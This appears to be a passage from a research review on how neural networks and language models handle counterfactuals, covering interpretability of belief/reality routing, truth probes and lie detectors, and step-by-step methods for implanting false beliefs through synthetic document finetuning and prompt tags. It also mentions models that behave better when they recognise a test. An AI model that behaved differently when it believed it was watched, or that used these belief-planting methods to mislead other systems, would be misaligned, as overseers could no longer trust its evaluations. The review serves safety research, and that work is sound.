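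Performance fell where the theory predicts. When a disturbance in the robot hand scaled the command, as in the worn motor, the score with the readout dropped to about −12%, which is worse than always guessing the average. The ordinary predictor still scored 41–42%. In another simulator, a pusher might or might not touch a block, so a small disturbance could decide whether the block moved at all. The formula scored between −44% and 6% on three measures of the block's velocity, while the best predictions made without the outcome scored 20–39%. This test used exact averages from the simulator, so a better network would not have helped.

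For the boat, the researchers varied the size of the eddies in the current. The interaction ratio was close to zero when the eddies were far larger than the boat, but reached 0.49 when the shortest eddies were only slightly longer than the boat. At that scale, two headings could take the boat into quite different water. All these tests were in simulation, where the researchers knew how the disturbance entered. Anyone working with a real machine would have to establish that separately.

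### Training on counterfactual answers

A simulator that can replay an event can also supply counterfactual outcomes as training targets. Training for the version of Do-PFN mentioned in the previous section included each case's outcomes with and without treatment. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) studied the idea in a simpler setting, using a small GPT-2-style transformer.

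Each training sequence has its own rule of the form

y = βx + u,

where β is the same throughout the sequence and u is a hidden disturbance that differs from one pair to the next. The network receives up to 50 pairs of x and y. It then receives the position of one pair in the list and a new value x′, and must predict what y would have been in that pair if x had been x′. The loss is the squared distance from the true counterfactual value.

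Suppose β is 2 and the chosen pair is x = 3, y = 7. The hidden u is then 7 − 6 = 1, and with x′ = 5 the answer is 10 + 1 = 11. The network must estimate β from all the pairs but take u from the chosen pair alone. It never receives u, only the answers that result from carrying it over. One can also write the calculation as

y + βx′ − βx,

which is residual reuse again, now as something the network has to learn instead of a formula that engineers apply to its output.

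This task requires the network to keep the fact and the hypothesis separate. If it replaced the real x = 3 with the hypothetical 5, it would infer that u = 7 − 10 = −3 and then predict 10 − 3 = 7, the actual outcome. A network that overwrites the facts would therefore always predict no change. The input format makes this separation easier because the hypothetical value always comes last.

After enough pairs, the transformer's predictions were close to the best possible. Older recurrent networks also learned the task, but less efficiently when the list was short. Miller and colleagues trained versions of the transformer with parts missing to find out which ones mattered. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, with layers that process each position separately. A version without attention never did better than guessing the average. Versions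 with only attention learned the task, and deeper networks did better than shallow ones with the same total number of attention heads, the units that move the information.

Failure without attention is expected, because the network then cannot bring the chosen pair to the position where it makes its prediction. The success of the attention-only versions and the effect of depth are more informative. The effect of depth suggests that the network solves the task in several steps. Miller and colleagues examined an eight-layer version on a related task about predator and prey populations. In the first layer, positions in the hypothetical sequence attended to the marker that introduces it. A head in the second layer copied information forward from the preceding position. These patterns show where the heads take information from, but testing whether the answers depend on that information would require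 disabling the heads.

The error also fell as the training sequences drew on more values of the hidden parameter behind β and u, and this held for test sequences from a different distribution. Similarly, the GFlowNet with two lights learned to use a hypothesis only if the hypothesis varied.

The network could also learn disturbances that residual reuse handles badly. Miller and colleagues trained one version on data in which u multiplies βx instead of adding to it, as with the worn motor. The correct answer is then y × x′/x, which for the cart gives 5 × (−10)/10 = −5, the right distance in reverse. This version's mean squared error was about 6% of the variance in the answers.

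The counterfactual targets contain information that recordings lack, so this success is consistent with the impossibility proof. Miller and colleagues show that the answer follows from the observed values if, for a given x, each outcome corresponds to exactly one value of u. Both U worlds satisfy this condition. If engineers trained one network on targets from the first world and another on targets from the second, the networks would receive identical inputs but learn opposite answers. Each would answer correctly for its own simulator, but ordinary records would not be enough to check whether that simulator matches reality.

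The experiments are also small. They use synthetic numbers instead of language, with two variables and no hidden common cause. In the main experiments, each x and y is a list of five numbers. With lists of 250, the training error stayed at the level of guessing the average. Every query in the main task contains a hypothetical value, so the results don't show what the network would do without one.

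### Would this run have happened anyway?

The bank example raises the same problem for forecasts. If depositors run on the bank after a forecast appears, would they have done so without the forecast?

The run is evidence that the bank was unsound. The joint probability of a forecast, a sound bank and a run is 0.46 × 0.20 = 0.092. For an unsound bank, it is 0.49 × 0.60 = 0.294. The probability that this bank was sound is therefore 0.092/(0.092 + 0.294) = 0.24. The rest of the answer depends on what kind of depositors the bank has.

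On one account, a forecast only ever adds to depositors' alarm. Any bank that would have a run without a forecast would also have one with it. Among sound banks with a forecast and a run, the share that would have had the run anyway is 0.05/0.20, or a quarter. Among unsound ones it is 0.30/0.60, or a half. The overall probability is

0.24 × 0.25 + 0.76 × 0.50 = 0.44.

On another account, some banks have depositors who panic only if there is a forecast, others have depositors who panic only if there isn't one, and no bank has depositors who would panic either way. If 20% of sound banks and 60% of unsound banks are of the first kind, and 5% of sound banks and 30% of unsound banks are of the second, every probability in the original example stays the same. But a bank that had a run after a forecast would not have had one without it, so the answer is 0.

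| Question | Forecasts only add alarm | Some depositors panic at silence |
|---|---|---|
| Run, with nothing supposed | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| Run, given N as learned | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Run, with N imposed | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Would this run have happened without the forecast? | 0.44 | 0 |

If a court banned forecasts for randomly chosen banks, 17.5% of those banks would have runs under either account. A network could therefore pass every check in the first section and still output 0.44 for the last question when the correct answer is 0. It would have handled the supposition correctly but learned the wrong account of how depositors behave, an error it could never have corrected from the records.

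Conversely, the network with the false belief in the bank example could answer the last question correctly. Its false belief affects only questions that leave open whether a forecast appeared, and this question states that one did. The network would therefore give the right answer if it modeled depositors correctly. The impossibility proof concerns which counterfactual is correct and does not settle whether a network represents the hypothesis as unreal.

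Residual reuse doesn't answer the forecast question. For an unsound bank, it would count the run that occurred as 1 and subtract the difference between the two risks, giving 1 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0.70. For an unsound bank that had a forecast and no run, it would give −0.30, which isn't a probability. A run either happens or doesn't, much as the pusher either touches the block or misses it. The formula might work for the amount of money withdrawn, if a forecast added roughly the same sum whatever the depositors' mood. If the forecast instead multiplied a panic already under way, the case would resemble the worn motor.

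The first account is more plausible because bad news rarely calms people, and someone who accepts that account can defend 0.44. That judgement comes from knowledge of depositors, not from the network's training data. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues can decide whether to release a forecast without this judgement, because it compares two interventions before either has happened. An auditor who asks afterwards whether the released forecast caused the run needs the judgement, and should ask which assumption about depositors produced the network's number.

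## Language models that hold a hypothesis and the facts in one text

The networks described so far receive a hypothesis through an input reserved for it, or at a fixed place in a sequence. A language model receives facts and hypotheses in a single text, and its basic training rewards only predicting the next word. In the text "In reality, the cup is red. If things were different, the cup would be blue", no separate label marks blue as hypothetical. Capable models can still answer questions about both colours correctly, so they must distinguish the two internally.

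Two July 2026 papers by Steele, Wen and Han look for the mechanism. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* studies texts in which a character has a false belief, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." *One mechanism for many mental spaces* extends the work to nine kinds of context, including hypotheticals, paintings, dreams and the past. The phrase "mental spaces" comes from Gilles Fauconnier, who argued that language handles all such contexts with a single operation, whereas formal semantics gives them different logics.

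### Reading and changing a network's internal state

At each layer, a transformer represents every word of a text as a list of a few thousand numbers, called the word's activation. In later layers this activation also reflects earlier words, so the activation at "cup" can contain information about a colour mentioned two sentences earlier.

Probing tests whether an activation contains a particular piece of information. Researchers run the model on a few hundred texts, record the activation at one position and train a simple classifier to predict the cup's colour from it. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the colour can be recovered from the activation, but this doesn't establish that the model uses that information.

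Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy an activation from the first run (the donor) into the second (the target), and let the second run continue. If the answer changes, something in the copied activation affects it. But a whole activation encodes the object and the grammar as well as the colour, so researchers can't tell from the change alone which of them affected the answer.

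Distributed Alignment Search narrows this down by copying only part of the activation:

new activation = target + P(donor − target)

Here P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along a few chosen directions, so the choice of directions determines what is copied. Suppose activations had only two numbers, (3, 1) in the target and (−1, 5) in the donor. Copying from the donor to the target along the first axis gives (−1, 1). Copying along the direction (1, 1) changes nothing, because both pairs have the same sum.

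An optimizer finds the directions by adjusting them, with the model's weights fixed, until copying along them makes the model give the desired answer as often as possible. The researchers then test the directions on texts not used in the search.

### One swap at the moment of asking

In the text about Anna's cup, the cup is blue in one context but red in reality. Models usually complete the sentence "The cup is" with "red", because they default to the stated reality when the sentence names no context. Steele and colleagues use a separate text, the donor, in which somebody believes that a different object is green. They copy the components of the donor's activation along a few learned directions into the activation at the last word of "The cup is".

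After the copy, every model tested answered with the colour Anna believed (here "blue") in every case. This suggests that the copy carried the information that the question concerns a belief. Had it carried a colour, the models would have answered with the donor's colour (here "green"). The reverse swap, from a donor about reality into a question about Anna's belief, produced the real colour every time. The paper calls these directions the router because they select which context the answer comes from.

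A similar search at the word that names the colour finds directions that carry the colour itself. The paper calls these the value slot. Directions chosen to change the model's answer about Anna's belief also changed its answer about reality, with 89–95% of their original effect. In OLMo-2, one of the three model families, the average for transfer from belief to reality and from reality to belief was 87%. These directions therefore control the colour in the model's answer in nearly the same way whether the colour is real or only believed.

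A probe at the same position still distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly in almost every layer. The model therefore encodes the difference at that word, but outside the directions that control the answer.

The separation therefore depends on the router. When Steele and colleagues removed the router's directions from an ordinary run, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. Its answers shifted towards the colour from the other context. Removing random directions had almost no effect. If hypotheticals work the same way, a model could store both the fact and the supposition correctly and still give the supposition as fact because the router failed.

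### How much hypotheticals share with other contexts

Steele and colleagues' wider study used three open models of about three billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B. Each text gave an object one of four colours in reality and another in an alternative context, then mentioned the object again without a colour. In texts about paintings, probes of Qwen's activation at that later mention identified the real colour with an accuracy of 0.96 and the alternative colour with 0.94, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Across all nine kinds of context, including "if things were different", accuracy for the alternative colour was 0.89–0.95.

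However, the colours are only weakly linked to their object. In texts with two objects, probes applied at the first object could read the second object's colours almost as well as the first's. This small difference disappeared after about sixteen sentences of filler. Qwen could still answer questions about both objects, so it probably goes back to the original sentences when a question requires it instead of keeping a lasting record.

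To find out whether hypotheticals have a router of their own, the researchers trained one on a single kind of context and applied it unchanged to the others. Their transfer index is

(success with the borrowed router − success with random directions) / (success with the context's own router − success with random directions).

On Qwen, a context's own router always succeeded, a router borrowed from another context succeeded about 82% of the time, and random directions succeeded about a third of the time. The index is therefore about (0.82 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.73. It was 0.89 on Pythia and 0.71 on Falcon3. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance that an index of at least 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon3 passed narrowly, and the index for each fell below 0.7 in at least one of three repeated runs.

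The result could also arise if the router marked only "the other context". Each of these texts contained reality and one alternative, so such a router would transfer well between all of them. Models can evidently make finer distinctions, since Qwen was right at least 85% of the time with up to four contexts in one text. Probes also transferred better between related contexts, such as "hypothetical" and "possibly", than between unrelated ones. But Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two unreal contexts can be separated. A text with a hypothetical cup, a painted cup and a real one would test this.

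Models distinguished what Alice believes now from what she "used to believe" and what she "would believe if the lights were on". But when asked what she "might believe", they often answered with the colour from her actual belief, and accuracy ranged from 4% to 62%. A user who phrases a hypothesis only as something that might be true may therefore get an answer about the actual case.

### Reporting a value and reasoning from it

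The same paper tests whether a model reasons from the same colour it reports. Under a rule in the text, blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben. The researchers searched separately for directions that change the reported colour and directions that change the recipient.

| Directions chosen to change | Colour changes | Recipient changes |
|---|---|---|
| the reported colour, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.00 | 0.00 |
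| the recipient, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| the reported colour, Falcon3-3B | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| the recipient, Falcon3-3B | 0.29 | 1.00 |

After the first intervention, Qwen might report a blue cup as red and still send it to Anna. The separation was only partial on Falcon3, and Pythia could not apply the rule well enough for the test to be informative. Each figure comes from a single training run.

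A network that reports a fact but reasons as though it were false fails the second mark of a supposition. The experiment shows that a small change inside a network can produce this mismatch, but not how often it occurs without such a change. Each text also had only one context, so the mismatch was never between a hypothesis and a fact.

### What a shared marker can and cannot establish

The three smaller models had no special training in hypotheticals or in following instructions, so next-word prediction alone can produce a marker that separates what a text presents as real from what it presents as unreal. This is plausible because a model can predict a story more easily if it keeps a character's mistakes separate from the plot. Ortega and colleagues recommended using different symbols for imposed and observed events, and ordinary grammar already has some such symbols, including "if" and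 "would".

But supposing something requires more than keeping it separate from the facts. In these texts, the sentence about the hypothetical usually states the colour, so the model only has to find it. To suppose that no forecast appeared, a model must also work out the consequences for the bank. Representing a painting or a memory does not require this calculation, so a marker that hypotheticals share with paintings is unlikely to specify it. None of the experiments tests whether the model treats the supposition as learned or as imposed.

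Here, "reality" also means only what the text calls real, because no model has prior knowledge of the colour of Anna's cup. A model with a false belief could pass all of these tests, because the belief would affect its answers only where the text left the matter open.

These results have other limits. The sentences follow templates, although the main effects survived some rewording. The evidence for a router shared across contexts comes from models of three billion parameters or fewer, and both papers come from the same three researchers. The baseline for success is also high. In one test on Qwen, copying along a single random direction produced the alternative colour 58% of the time, compared with 88% for one learned direction and 100% for four.

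Steele and colleagues also discuss Sutter and colleagues (2025), who showed that a sufficiently flexible alignment method can match any network to any algorithm. Distributed Alignment Search is less flexible because it uses only linear directions, but it still searches for whatever changes the answer, so it may find a direction that the model doesn't normally use. The removal experiment best addresses this concern because it disrupts the model's ordinary processing. Steele and colleagues ran it on the routers for belief and reality, but the evidence for hypotheticals is mainly transfer between contexts.

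### When the hypothesis contradicts stored knowledge

A harder case arises when the model learned the facts in training instead of reading them in the text. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

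The tests on commercial models used chains of causes. Each prompt stated that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about a further effect, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the statement agreed with common knowledge, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100%. When it added something new, such as rain causing a boy to eat vegetables, they scored 60–75%. When it contradicted common knowledge, they scored near 50%. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step did not prevent this drop, and finetuning it on 160 examples helped only slightly.

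These errors are nearly the opposite of false belief. The models often ignored the premise and answered from what they had learned, whereas a false believer has no competing fact to interfere with the belief. In the bank example, a similar error would be to return 0.391 for the risk of a run even when the query includes the premise that no forecast exists.

There is some reason to doubt the size of the drop, however. In one question, the premise is that heavy rain causes deserts to expand, and the model must say whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth. The intended answer is yes, but that depends on whether expanding deserts lead to more cacti and on how much of rain's ordinary effect still holds under the premise. A model could reason sensibly and still be marked wrong. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better.

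The paper's experiments on small transformers avoid these ambiguities. Yamin and colleagues trained them from scratch on an artificial network of facts, until they could combine two stored facts to answer new questions. They then finetuned them on three kinds of question with a false premise:

- The premise changes the first fact needed: if Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?
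- It changes the second fact: if Paris were in Italy, where would the Eiffel Tower be?
- It changes nothing relevant: if New York were in Canada, where would the Eiffel Tower be?

Early in finetuning, the transformers learned to repeat the last item in the premise. This gives "Italy" for the second question, which is right, and "Canada" for the third, which is wrong. They never became good at the third kind of question, although it made up a third of the examples. The same transformers quickly learned to write out their intermediate steps, so finetuning itself was not the obstacle.

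Mixing the counterfactual questions into the original training worked much better. Accuracy approached 100% even on the worst of the three kinds of question. Marking the counterfactual examples with a special token sped up learning but was not necessary. Questions with an irrelevant premise require the stored facts, so success on them also shows that the model retained those facts. This fits the GFlowNet example with two lights, since the network kept training on the plain facts alongside questions that set them aside. Yamin and colleagues still warn that counterfactual data can harm performance on factual tasks.

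Instructions only partly keep a model's stored knowledge separate from the passage it is given. In *Task Matters* (2025), models told to rely only on a passage still drew on stored knowledge, and models told to ignore the passage were still influenced by it. The passage had less influence when it was implausible.

Language models may have no fixed component that handles the conflict. Earlier work proposed that some attention heads promote stored facts and others promote facts from the text. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) tested this by switching heads off. Half of the heads that most strongly promoted the text's answer in one type of conflict had the opposite effect in another. A router found using sentences about invented cups may therefore behave differently when the competing fact comes from the model's weights.

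### Whether the known fact stays represented

A stored fact can intrude only if the model still represents it in some form. Studies of role-play test for this more directly, using probes that classify statements as true or false from the model's activations. A later section discusses how reliable these probes are.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as people from the past, including Darwin, and it adopted these identities reliably. They then scored how its activations represented various claims, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Some of the claims were accepted in the period but are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether. These scored close to other falsehoods on the same topics that the historical figure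 would have rejected. Finetuning the model on 300 in-character answers moved the accepted falsehoods by only 0.05.

The role did have a small effect. For all fifteen historical roles, prompting lowered scores less for claims the figure accepted than for claims the figure would have rejected. The finetuned models also backed down easily. When they asserted a period falsehood and someone objected that many experts disagree, they stood by it only 14% of the time, often while staying in character. They defended true statements from the same period 65% of the time.

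von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used roles that deny well-known facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They took a true answer and a false one to the same question and placed each after the prompt that sets up the role, so the prompt could not reveal which was which. A new probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.976, meaning that it almost always rated a true answer above a false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The model's activations therefore still separated truth from falsehood by the standards of its default assistant, even in a context where it would normally assert the falsehood.

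Other probes gave the opposite impression. One based on the follow-up question "Did you lie?" scored 0.328 on the same answers, so it usually rated the falsehoods higher. Von Klinski and colleagues attribute such failures to training data in which true answers were also the likely ones or the ones that followed instructions. They trained their own probe partly on examples where the instructions called for a wrong answer. It did least well on fictional roles, which include the role most like a counterfactual supposition, a character from a world where the Nazis won the war.

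Together these studies suggest that a model largely keeps representing a fact it knows while speaking as someone who denies it. But they use roles, and none probes a model while it reasons from an explicit "suppose that". Such reasoning requires the model to draw conclusions rather than say what a character would say, and the sorting-rule experiment indicates that these two tasks can depend on different parts of an activation.

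The result may also depend on how the prompt presents the falsehood. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that surrounding text changes how true a sentence appears to a probe, even when the text is irrelevant. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that when prompts presented false claims as facts, ordinary truth probes classified the claims as true and the original facts as false. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and Gemini's answers suggested that it had accepted this. Instructions to pretend to be Qwen or to play much less plausible characters did not have the same effect. The paper suggests that plausibility may determine how far a model believes its prompt. If so, a supposition that could easily be true would be the hardest to keep separate from the facts.

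## False claims in the prompt, in the weights and behind a trained tag

Safety researchers sometimes want a language model to believe something false. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so they might want it to believe that the test is real use. They can state the false claim in the prompt or train the model on text that assumes it. In a method from 2026 that combines the two, researchers first train the model to treat whatever a tag contains as its own knowledge, then put the claim inside that tag in the prompt.

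### A claim in an ordinary prompt

A sentence in a prompt could be a premise the user wants granted, a report of what somebody said or a mistake, and the model has to work out which. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) examines a case where the prompt gives the model all the information it needs to do this. Each prompt contains a four-option multiple-choice question and states which letter a predictor chose, such as D, and what percentage of the time the predictor is right. Only that percentage changes between versions.

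On a four-option question, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is guessing, so its choice of D should change nothing. If it is right 5% of the time, its choice should count against D. Assuming that its errors fall evenly on the wrong options, it names D with probability 0.05 when D is correct and 0.95/3 = 0.32 when another option is, so the odds on D should fall to about a sixth of what they were. If it is never right, D must be wrong. Both models in the experiment, one Gemma and one Qwen, moved towards D at 25% and even at 0%, and they moved further at 1% than at 5%. They were responding to the letter itself, rather than judging the report by its source or following an instruction to suppose that D was right.

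A claim in an ordinary prompt can therefore influence a model's answer even if the model neither believes it nor treats it as a proper supposition. To compare it with a claim learned in training, researchers need a measure of belief that tests more than whether the model repeats the claim.

### Writing a world in which the claim is true

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. The claim can be false, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues describe their procedure in *Believe It or Not*.

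1. The researchers start from a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and then specific ideas for each type. It writes the documents and revises them.
3. The researchers put the same marker at the start of every document and mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
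4. They finetune the model to predict the text of this mixture, leaving the marker out of the loss.

The marker and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations. The documents average about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of 20 million tokens of false text. Belief usually appeared after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

The universe context specifies what else would be different if the claim were true, which a bare claim leaves open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the year might have a different length, or some further mechanism might keep it the same. In the bank example, what else changed depended on whether the hypothesis was allowed to change its own causes. Here the writer of the universe context decides this, and the model learns the result along with the claim. Documents about a bank with no forecast would probably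 explain why none appeared, and the explanation would be evidence about the bank's health. The trained model would then resemble someone who had learned that there was no forecast, and its training would not have shown it the effect of banning forecasts.

The documents also contain details that nobody chose. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes how Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, uses the method. At one point Apollo's synthetic data contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times. Apollo now gives the document writer a list of things to avoid and some random names to use.

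### Measuring the depth of a belief

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth in three ways.

- **Generality.** The model should use the claim in tasks that don't mention it. A model that believes the claim about cakes should write code for a smart oven accordingly, and should allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** The model should keep to the claim when somebody challenges it or tells it to examine its own beliefs.
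- **Internal representation.** The claim should look like a true statement to probes of the model's activations.

They used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims, which they grouped by how easily a model might accept them.

| Class of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
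| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers compared training on synthetic documents with two methods that take less compute. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights that link a subject to an object, so that the model links "the ideal temperature for baking a cake" to 450°F, for example. Direct editing did badly throughout, often installing one consequence of the claim and leaving the others unchanged.

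Prompted models and models trained on documents both passed the tests of generality, except on egregious claims. One should expect this even if the prompted model is only supposing the claim is true, since supposing a claim leads to the same conclusions as believing it, including distant ones.

The models differed when the researchers told each one that it had just learned something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Models trained on documents changed their answers only slightly, while prompted models went back to the truth much more often. Prompted models also often gave up the claim in a four-turn debate with Claude, whereas most document-trained models defended it with details from the universe context. Slocum and colleagues count it as a failure to implant the claim when a prompted model gives it up, but this is correct behaviour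 if the claim is treated as a supposition. The instruction to answer from actual belief has nearly the same effect as leaving N out of a query in the bank example.

An explicit supposition gave the same pattern. The researchers put the false universe context in a prompt and told the model to pretend it was true. The model did well on direct questions about the claim but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

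Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, showed no consistent decline in its trained beliefs when it wrote up to 1,200 tokens of thought before answering. It changed its position in at most about 10% of its chains of reasoning. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning does little to reward models for criticising what they already believe. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

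### Where the measures disagree

The model with the false claim about gravity used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems. When the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false, so the two tests gave opposite results on whether it believed the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that this is normal because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a tester could look up, so choosing a metric is the hard part.

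Højmark and Scheurer often found the opposite combination, in which models recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but did not use it in their reasoning or actions during a realistic task. These models met only the first half of the working definition of belief. Training on documents closer to the task helped. A model trained on documents saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not apply this when it edited a program, but documents about regulators and that particular kind of program could make it act on the fact. Højmark and Scheurer also stopped putting a marker at the start of each document, since it seemed to tie the knowledge to a cue that was missing in the task.

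The probe results were also mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. They did the same for claims in a prompt, as the previous section described, so they did not detect the difference that the challenges had exposed. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

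The researchers found that one component of this probe responded to hypothetical scenarios and shifted the probe's output towards "false". Finetuning may therefore store some false claims in a form that resembles a hypothesis, even though the model asserts them. But another component responded to how normal a text is, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe might be detecting the documents' style, in which case its success would not be evidence that the model disbelieves the claims.

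### Consistent documents and credible sources

To find out what makes the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones that were vague, contradicted the universe context in places and had unfilled blanks for names. Claude then revised them to improve one feature at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each increased belief substantially, while making the documents look realistic increased it much less.

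The variety of the documents also mattered. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context answered direct questions about the claim nearly as well as one trained on 40,000 varied documents, but it did much worse on tasks that depended on the claim indirectly.

Belief stayed almost the same whether the researchers attributed the content to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat, but this revision changed more of the text, so the cause is unclear. The finding about sources is discouraging for anyone who expects a network to give less weight to a claim because it came from a poor source. Contextualization, the labelling scheme in the Scientist AI proposal, doesn't depend on the network doing this, because it rewrites the claim itself as a record of who said what.

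Models can learn to trust some sources more than others if their training data shows which ones are reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which the training data also contained examples that agreed with one group of sources and contradicted another. The models then absorbed more of what the first group said. In the experiments on belief depth, nothing in the documents showed that a well-known institution was right or an invented one wrong, so the model had no basis for learning to treat them differently.

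### Labelling the documents as false

A label marking a document as false should be harder to ignore than an obscure source. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false world and identified which parts were untrue. Another version labelled the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

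The notices reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the rest. When asked whether a document with a notice was trustworthy, the models easily recognised that it was false, but training on it still changed their beliefs. The researchers got the same result when they replaced the documents with conversations and put the notice at the start of the user's question or the assistant's reply.

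A different label did prevent belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which the assistant went along with the claim, each preceded by a system prompt that called the universe context false and told the model to pretend otherwise. When they then ran the ordinary tests without the system prompt, the model believed none of the claims. A similar instruction placed above documents instead of conversations prevented belief in egregious claims but not in all the others.

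Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction sends the training updates to a part of the model that handles role-play, leaving the part that answers sincerely unchanged. Research on inoculation prompting offers a related explanation that is easier to test. When training examples contain an unwanted trait, engineers add a prompt that asks for that trait during training and remove the prompt afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time", argues that such a prompt already brings the model close to the behaviour in the examples. Training then puts less pressure on the model to generalise the trait, and the model may show it only when the prompt is present. Only prompts whose meaning fits the trait have this effect.

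A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), whose subtitle begins "Instructing LLMs to misbehave", gives a rough formula for the idea. The prompt leaves a gap between what the model already does and what the training examples reward. Training closes this gap, and a fraction k of the resulting change carries over to queries without the prompt. A smaller gap means less carries over, so engineers should choose the prompt that draws out the unwanted trait most strongly before training.

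The same arithmetic could account for the two labels on false claims. Suppose a model gives a false claim log-odds of −4, a probability of 0.02, and training must raise this to 6.9 in the labelled text. Let k be one half, as in the GFlowNet example where the hypothesis never varied. If the label is a notice that doesn't change the model's predictions, training has to close the full gap of 10.9. Half of that change carries over, so the log-odds without the label end at 1.45, a probability of 0.81. An instruction to pretend might by itself raise the log-odds to 6, leaving training a gap of only 0.9. The log-odds without the instruction would then end at −3.55, a probability of 0.03.

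On this explanation, the label protects the model if it already accounts for the false text that follows, and calling the text false is not enough. The explanation is incomplete because the longer notice, which also summarised the document's claims, should have closed part of the gap. Perhaps models follow instructions more readily in conversations than when the instructions appear above documents, which would also explain why pretending worked better in conversations. The researchers did not measure the gap, so this remains a conjecture.

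*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training on false claims that are marked as false and paired with a fact-checker's correction. The model learns to produce the correction or reject the claim, whereas in the experiments with notices the model learned to produce the false text itself. The paper acknowledges that the "immunization becomes poison" if the labels are unclear.

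### A tag that introduces knowledge

Training a model on synthetic documents to make it believe false claims requires a new run for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to use a single run to train a model to believe any claim in a particular part of its prompt. They call the method prompt-conditioned synthetic document finetuning, and it is a form of amortized inference.

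1. A language model writes 10,280 false claims on 31 subjects, divided among the same four classes as before. The main training run uses 1,025 of them.
2. Other models write about 500 documents for each claim. As with ordinary synthetic documents, all of them assume the claim, and a final edit removes doubts and any hint of the truth.
3. Each training example begins with a system prompt that contains one claim inside a tag labelled "facts". A document about that claim follows.
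4. The loss covers only the document. The model, Qwen3-8B, therefore learns what kind of text comes after a tagged claim.
5. Some tags contain true claims, so that the tag doesn't become a sign of falsehood. The mixture also includes ordinary instructions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim, together with the answers that the original model gave.
6. At test time, the researchers put a claim that never appeared in training inside the tag and use the model as a normal assistant.

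In one test, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user asked how old the company was. The model's reasoning included the words "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995", and it answered 28 years, assuming the year was 2023. The original model also sometimes answered as if tagged claims were true, but it nearly always attributed them to the prompt.

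The paper defines the belief rate as the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions about unseen claims, it reports 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in claims. The last two rates may be somewhat high, because an appendix that excludes answers citing the prompt gives about 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000. For claims from two public datasets, which did not come from the same generator, the corresponding rates were about 0.16 and 0.6.

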